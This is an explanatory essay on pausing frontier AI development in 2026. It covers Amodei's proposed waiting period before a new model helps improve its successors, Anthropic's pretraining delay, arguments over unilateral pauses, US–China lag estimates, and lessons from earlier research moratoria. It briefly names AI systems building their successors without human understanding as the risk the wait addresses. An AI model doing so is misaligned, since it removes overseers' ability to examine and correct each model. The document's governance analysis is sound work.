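In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit, the most concrete new idea, would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

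He presents the wait as a way to restrict some uses of AI in AI development while allowing others. Companies have used AI for years to filter training data or make their chips run more efficiently, and he sees no need to stop that. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without any human intervention or understanding. A waiting period would give people some time to examine each model before it helped shape the next.

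Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the proposal on its own. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei calls it an experiment. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

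Two papers have estimated how much such waits would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delay to AI that can fully automate AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
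|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

*Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.*

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The similar results are not independent evidence, since both groups used models from the AI Futures Project. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

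Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining even one year would require a wait of nearly six months. The proposed agency could order a wait that long, but Amodei's opening figure of 14 days would not gain a year. Lifland still thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile, partly because the company will learn how to operate under such a rule.

The waiting period also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to protect its position. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so it burdens the leader most and might hardly affect a company that is catching up.

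### Should a careful company stop first?

Some people want a careful company to stop all frontier work without waiting for anyone else. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and opposes it in his post "Against SURA". As a fallback, he wants the careful companies to use their shared lead to work on safety.

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so one that stopped alone might fall behind within months. If all the careful companies slowed together, they would only have to worry about less careful companies behind them. But September's endorsements did not settle which companies are careful, when they should slow down, or how they could trust each other to do it.

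Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, argues that trailing firms would catch up with a company that stopped. He is probably right about its closest competitors, which have their own researchers and data centres and depend little on its work. Companies further behind rely more on spillover from the leaders' work, but they could switch to copying whichever leader was still active. A halt by one company would therefore remove much less spillover than a halt by all the leaders.

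Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a limited pause that ends if nobody follows. That condition limits the harm if the pause turns out to be a mistake. The pause would also test the claim that nobody else would stop, which people on both sides now make mostly from theory. But competitors who know about the condition can wait for the pause to end.

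The Soviet Union unilaterally halted its nuclear tests in 1958. The United States stopped too, but only after the Soviet Union had resumed, and Eisenhower was also under other pressures, so it is hard to know how much the Soviet halt contributed to the American decision.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by competing at the frontier to set an example, Anthropic also induces competitors to race towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate anyway. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". To the extent that it does, a leader that stopped would slow its rivals, which weakens the argument that they would carry on regardless.

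Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, before negotiations begin. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious while diplomats try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Unlike SURA, this plan has a condition for restarting, and it would not have one company stop while its American competitors continue.

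Much of Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that with the right choices companies can make the risks very small, and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If Amodei is right, the American lead might cover a useful part of the time needed. If Lifland is right, it cannot, and a deal with China is probably necessary. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

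Better evidence could narrow these factual disagreements. A separate ethical dispute is whether a company may impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it, on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do so. If total risk is all that matters, continuing is justified only when the company's presence at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely. Others hold a company responsible for the danger it creates, whatever its rivals do. Coxon left Anthropic and called its conduct irresponsible, while Hubinger endorsed his warning but was still leading safety work there.

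The first view is hard to apply honestly because the company estimating whether its presence helps also profits by continuing, and it cannot easily find out what would have happened in its absence. A limited pause would produce some evidence on that question, which is a good reason to prefer Irving's version to an indefinite stop.

### Steps taken by December

Anthropic also came closer to stopping by delaying the pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

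| Step | Who took it | State by early December 2026 | Is it a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | At work | No, but it helps verify one |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic | Under way | Yes, for one training run |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment | Yes, briefly, for one use of each such model |
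| No sale of shares to the public in 2026 | OpenAI | Announced in September | No |

Altman said OpenAI made the decision because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Staying private may relieve some pressure from investors, but it does not slow any research.

The pretraining delay is a narrow unilateral pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model late without much changing when AI becomes dangerous.

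According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the delay runs from November to January, so Anthropic had already begun it when Amodei disclosed it. Competitors therefore could not have matched it from the start, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on their doing so. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

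## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI training

Seven conditions made earlier pauses easier to keep, or easier to replace with something that lasted. No pause had all of them.

| Pause | Few capable actors | Visible activity | Scarce input | Low profit from continuing | Substitute for the work | Short, with a clear way out | Law followed | Did insiders comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
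| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Never agreed |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | At first | Yes, after it collapsed | Until 1961 |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No proven breach |
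| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US virus funding, 2014–17 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No known breach |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | One known breach |
| Anti-satellite tests, since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No known breach |
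| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Not yet | No general pause |

*Each entry is a rough judgement, and "partly" covers a wide range.*

The two nuclear test moratoria are the most useful comparison. Both met the first three conditions, but only the later one has lasted. It began when the big powers had little left to test and could simulate the rest, which was not true in 1958. Frontier AI is closer to the 1958 moratorium, because companies expect a great deal from the next training run and have no other way to get the same result.

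### Few capable actors

About a dozen companies train models at or near the frontier, nearly all of them American or Chinese. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

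The six months depend on the American lead, which several groups have measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares American and Chinese models using an index that combines many tests. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download; the best open-weight models are Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compare the two kinds of model on hacking skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares them on general ability.

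| Who measured | Who is behind | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
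| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the difference comes from the dates used. Epoch's seven months is an average over three years, while Raschka's figure describes a single day. A lag also grows by a day every day until a better follower appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers had been able to use it online since 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of 52 days.

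The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as catching up, because a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can use the leading model just above the follower, the one just below it, or a line fitted through all the leading models. Raschka uses the first leading model that matched or beat the follower, which tends to make the lag look shorter than a fitted line would.

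Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index in early 2026. Epoch also found that the frontier had gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either the leaders had sped up by 2026, or comparing release dates made the followers look closer than they were.

These figures all exclude unreleased models. Anthropic held back its first Mythos models for about four months, which is longer than the gap Raschka measured. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

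How long a pause could last depends on which figure is used for the lead. With a spillover share of one half, the simple delay formula gives 14 months for a seven-month lead and six months for a three-month lead, so a government that planned on the wrong figure would be off by eight months.

### Spillover from American models

The AI Futures Project's claim that an American slowdown would also slow China depends on how much Chinese companies gain by distilling American models and stealing American algorithms.

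Anthropic's *2028* also argues that copying, through distillation, helps keep China close, as does the evasion of chip controls. It estimates that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that smuggled chips and stolen advances could keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five. Both estimates combine the effects of copying and access to chips, but an American slowdown would reduce only the copying. Anthropic would also profit from a crackdown on distillation, because it sells the kind of model that others distil.

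Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether copying explains most Chinese advances. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers grew up and studied there. The article adds that most laboratories distil models, including one another's. These are good reasons to expect Chinese progress to continue without American help, but it could be slower, because even excellent researchers can save months by copying.

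The distribution of chips fits either view. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a seventh of the US share. They may have copied a lot, found more efficient methods of their own, or obtained chips that weren't counted.

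The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody seems to have measured its size. Its own proposals could increase spillover. One would require American companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Publication would stop companies from passing off ordinary development as safety work, but it would also give Chinese developers the research for free. Serving more customers would also produce more answers for those developers to train on.

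### Chips as the scarce input

AI meets this condition better than it meets any of the others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in a 2026 essay that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies. These include ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Countries that wanted to enforce a pause could use these companies as a choke point, much as nuclear agreements use plutonium and enriched uranium.

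Unlike plutonium, AI chips have many everyday uses, so an agreement has to control what people do with them rather than take them away. The stock is also growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The MIRI draft would require tracking new chips and also locating existing ones, because even a small share of a huge stock could be enough to train a dangerous model.

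### What observers can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines during construction, and a site that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as a city. Sales records show where many of the chips went. The draft would combine this evidence with intelligence work, inspections on demand and whistleblower reports.

But a photograph does not show what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A company can also spread one training run over several sites. The draft would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

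It would also ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit.

Barnett's objection to limits on computing power applies here, since better methods would soon make them too loose. The draft expects the computing power needed for a given ability to fall by two-thirds a year. At that rate, five chips would be about as useful after one year as 16 were at the start, and after three years a single chip would be more than enough to match the original 16. A breakthrough could also cut the requirement without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it to about a seventh, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

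Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, in which the computing power required halves every eight months. If the leader paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. But the study he relies on gives a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

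The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Even so, researchers can develop good methods in an ordinary office, where satellite images would not reveal the work.

### Relocation and secret programmes

Frontier training is harder to move abroad than embryo editing, which may need only one willing foreign clinic. A developer needs thousands of chips and a place to run them, but it could rent an existing data centre and send its algorithms there within hours. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, about 18 percent of new computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China, more than China received. Much of the computing power in those other countries may belong to American companies, which American law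 could still reach.

None of the main 2026 proposals appears to expressly bind military or classified programmes. The White House Accord relies on promises by companies, and Amodei's proposed law and the AI Futures Project's options are also aimed at companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between states that caps the computing power used for training. Such a cap would formally cover a defence ministry, but he leaves verification to other researchers.

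The 2025 MIRI draft gives the problem more weight, and names covert state projects and countries that never join as the two main threats to its agreement. According to the draft, large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but governments might build them once they saw how superintelligence would affect their power.

A secret AI programme would be easier to find than Biopreparat was, because it would need many chips and a lot of electricity. A government could still run one inside a data centre that officially does something else. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret state effort to improve algorithms. The surveillance needed to rule out such projects everywhere would be frightening in itself.

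### Profit and substitutes

The condition that little profit is at stake fails more clearly for AI than for any earlier case. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 had nothing to sell. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts investment in AI at $581.7 billion. The return on much of that investment depends on future models being better than present ones.

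Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and see AI mainly as something to put to use. If so, they would give up less than American companies would by halting frontier training, and they would also have less reason to think a halt was necessary.

AI companies that stop training new models could still sell their existing ones, which both MIRI and the AI Futures Project would allow. The MIRI draft also exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. These allowances would protect much of the industry's present revenue, so a pause would cost less than a ban on AI. But selling existing models is a weaker substitute for training new ones than simulation is for nuclear testing, since simulation provides most of the information that a test would. Carlsmith expects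 that doing without general, autonomous AI would be a greater sacrifice than people who favour specialised tools tend to hope.

### A clear way out

The gene-splicing pause was easy to accept partly because everyone could see how it would end. In work on AI, Finke examined the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the main nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None defines when its purpose has been met and its restrictions can end. The exit terms mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave.

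He wants a condition for relaxing the limits that reflects the real danger, leaves countries some control, is easy to check and has worked before, in that order of importance. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to whether AI has become safer. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, anyone who opposed relaxation could block it by causing an accident. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments may not accept its verdict.

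He recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. Members who gave notice as soon as building began would be free to resume when the outsider was ready to start its training run. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier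 study, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

Four months looks reasonable as a maximum, but it depends on members detecting construction on the first day and being able to restart quickly. An outsider that rented a finished data centre would need less time. As Finke acknowledges, the period would have to shrink if building became faster. Requiring notice would also prevent a surprise like Khrushchev's in 1961, as long as members obeyed the rule.

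A limit on computing power alone makes the five-year term harder to defend. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every eight months, training would become about 180 times more efficient over five years. Finke accepts that his limit would not stop progress. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research, long before the new organisation had to finish its work.

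### Countries that refuse to join

Finke would let members respond to a dangerous outsider by leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft would have them stop the outsider instead, first by denying it chips and chipmaking equipment, then through diplomacy and economic sanctions, and finally by disrupting its AI projects if nothing else worked. The draft compares this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Members could start the pause voluntarily, but non-members would have little choice about complying.

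According to the draft, the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country to join, partly by offering security and access to AI. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. It would not work against the United States or China, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Sanctions also failed to stop North Korea's nuclear tests, although that country was poor and isolated.

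The two plans also differ in how long the halt would last. MIRI is prepared for a halt of decades, and suggests lifting it only after alignment research has had years of proven success and experts agree that its methods work. Finke's shorter halt is easier for a government to accept, but it could end before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe.

### Law that follows

By December 2026, no AI pause had led to binding rules, and neither had that autumn's voluntary steps yet. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require its companies to slow down almost immediately. Besides the rule on computing power, it suggests temporarily halting improvements, or letting companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Its preferred long-term system would cap the risk each company may create. Its example of a cap, less than 1 percent existential risk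 a month, is very loose, because a company at that limit would run a risk of more than 11 percent a year.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly examine a company's evidence of safety without sharing its secrets with competitors. The United States and China, however, have no neutral regulator that both would trust. If Chinese inspectors examined an American model closely enough to judge its safety, American officials would assume Beijing had its secrets. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop verification methods, which might eventually reduce this problem.

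### The case for limited restraint

Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, but he thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He also expects those years to be the most valuable, because safety researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

He weighs this against the harm of waiting. About 0.75 percent of people die each year of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and he puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could easily achieve that reduction each year for years, though perhaps not for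 decades.

The calculation is useful because it does not require a pause to be permanent or perfect. Its weakness is that nobody knows how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. If the risk starts at only 1 percent, a long delay can achieve little, and Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who ignore this.

He also worries that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit might abuse its power, and that democracies that hold back could lose their lead to authoritarian states. These are serious objections to some kinds of pause, but they apply much less to one company slowing down by itself, because that needs no world authority and risks only the company's own lead.

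Carlsmith prefers repeated checks to one long pause. Developers would have to show that each new level of AI capability was safe before going further, and regulators could relax the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. Relaxing it would keep careful developers from falling hopelessly behind, but it would also weaken the safety requirement just as the competition became most dangerous.
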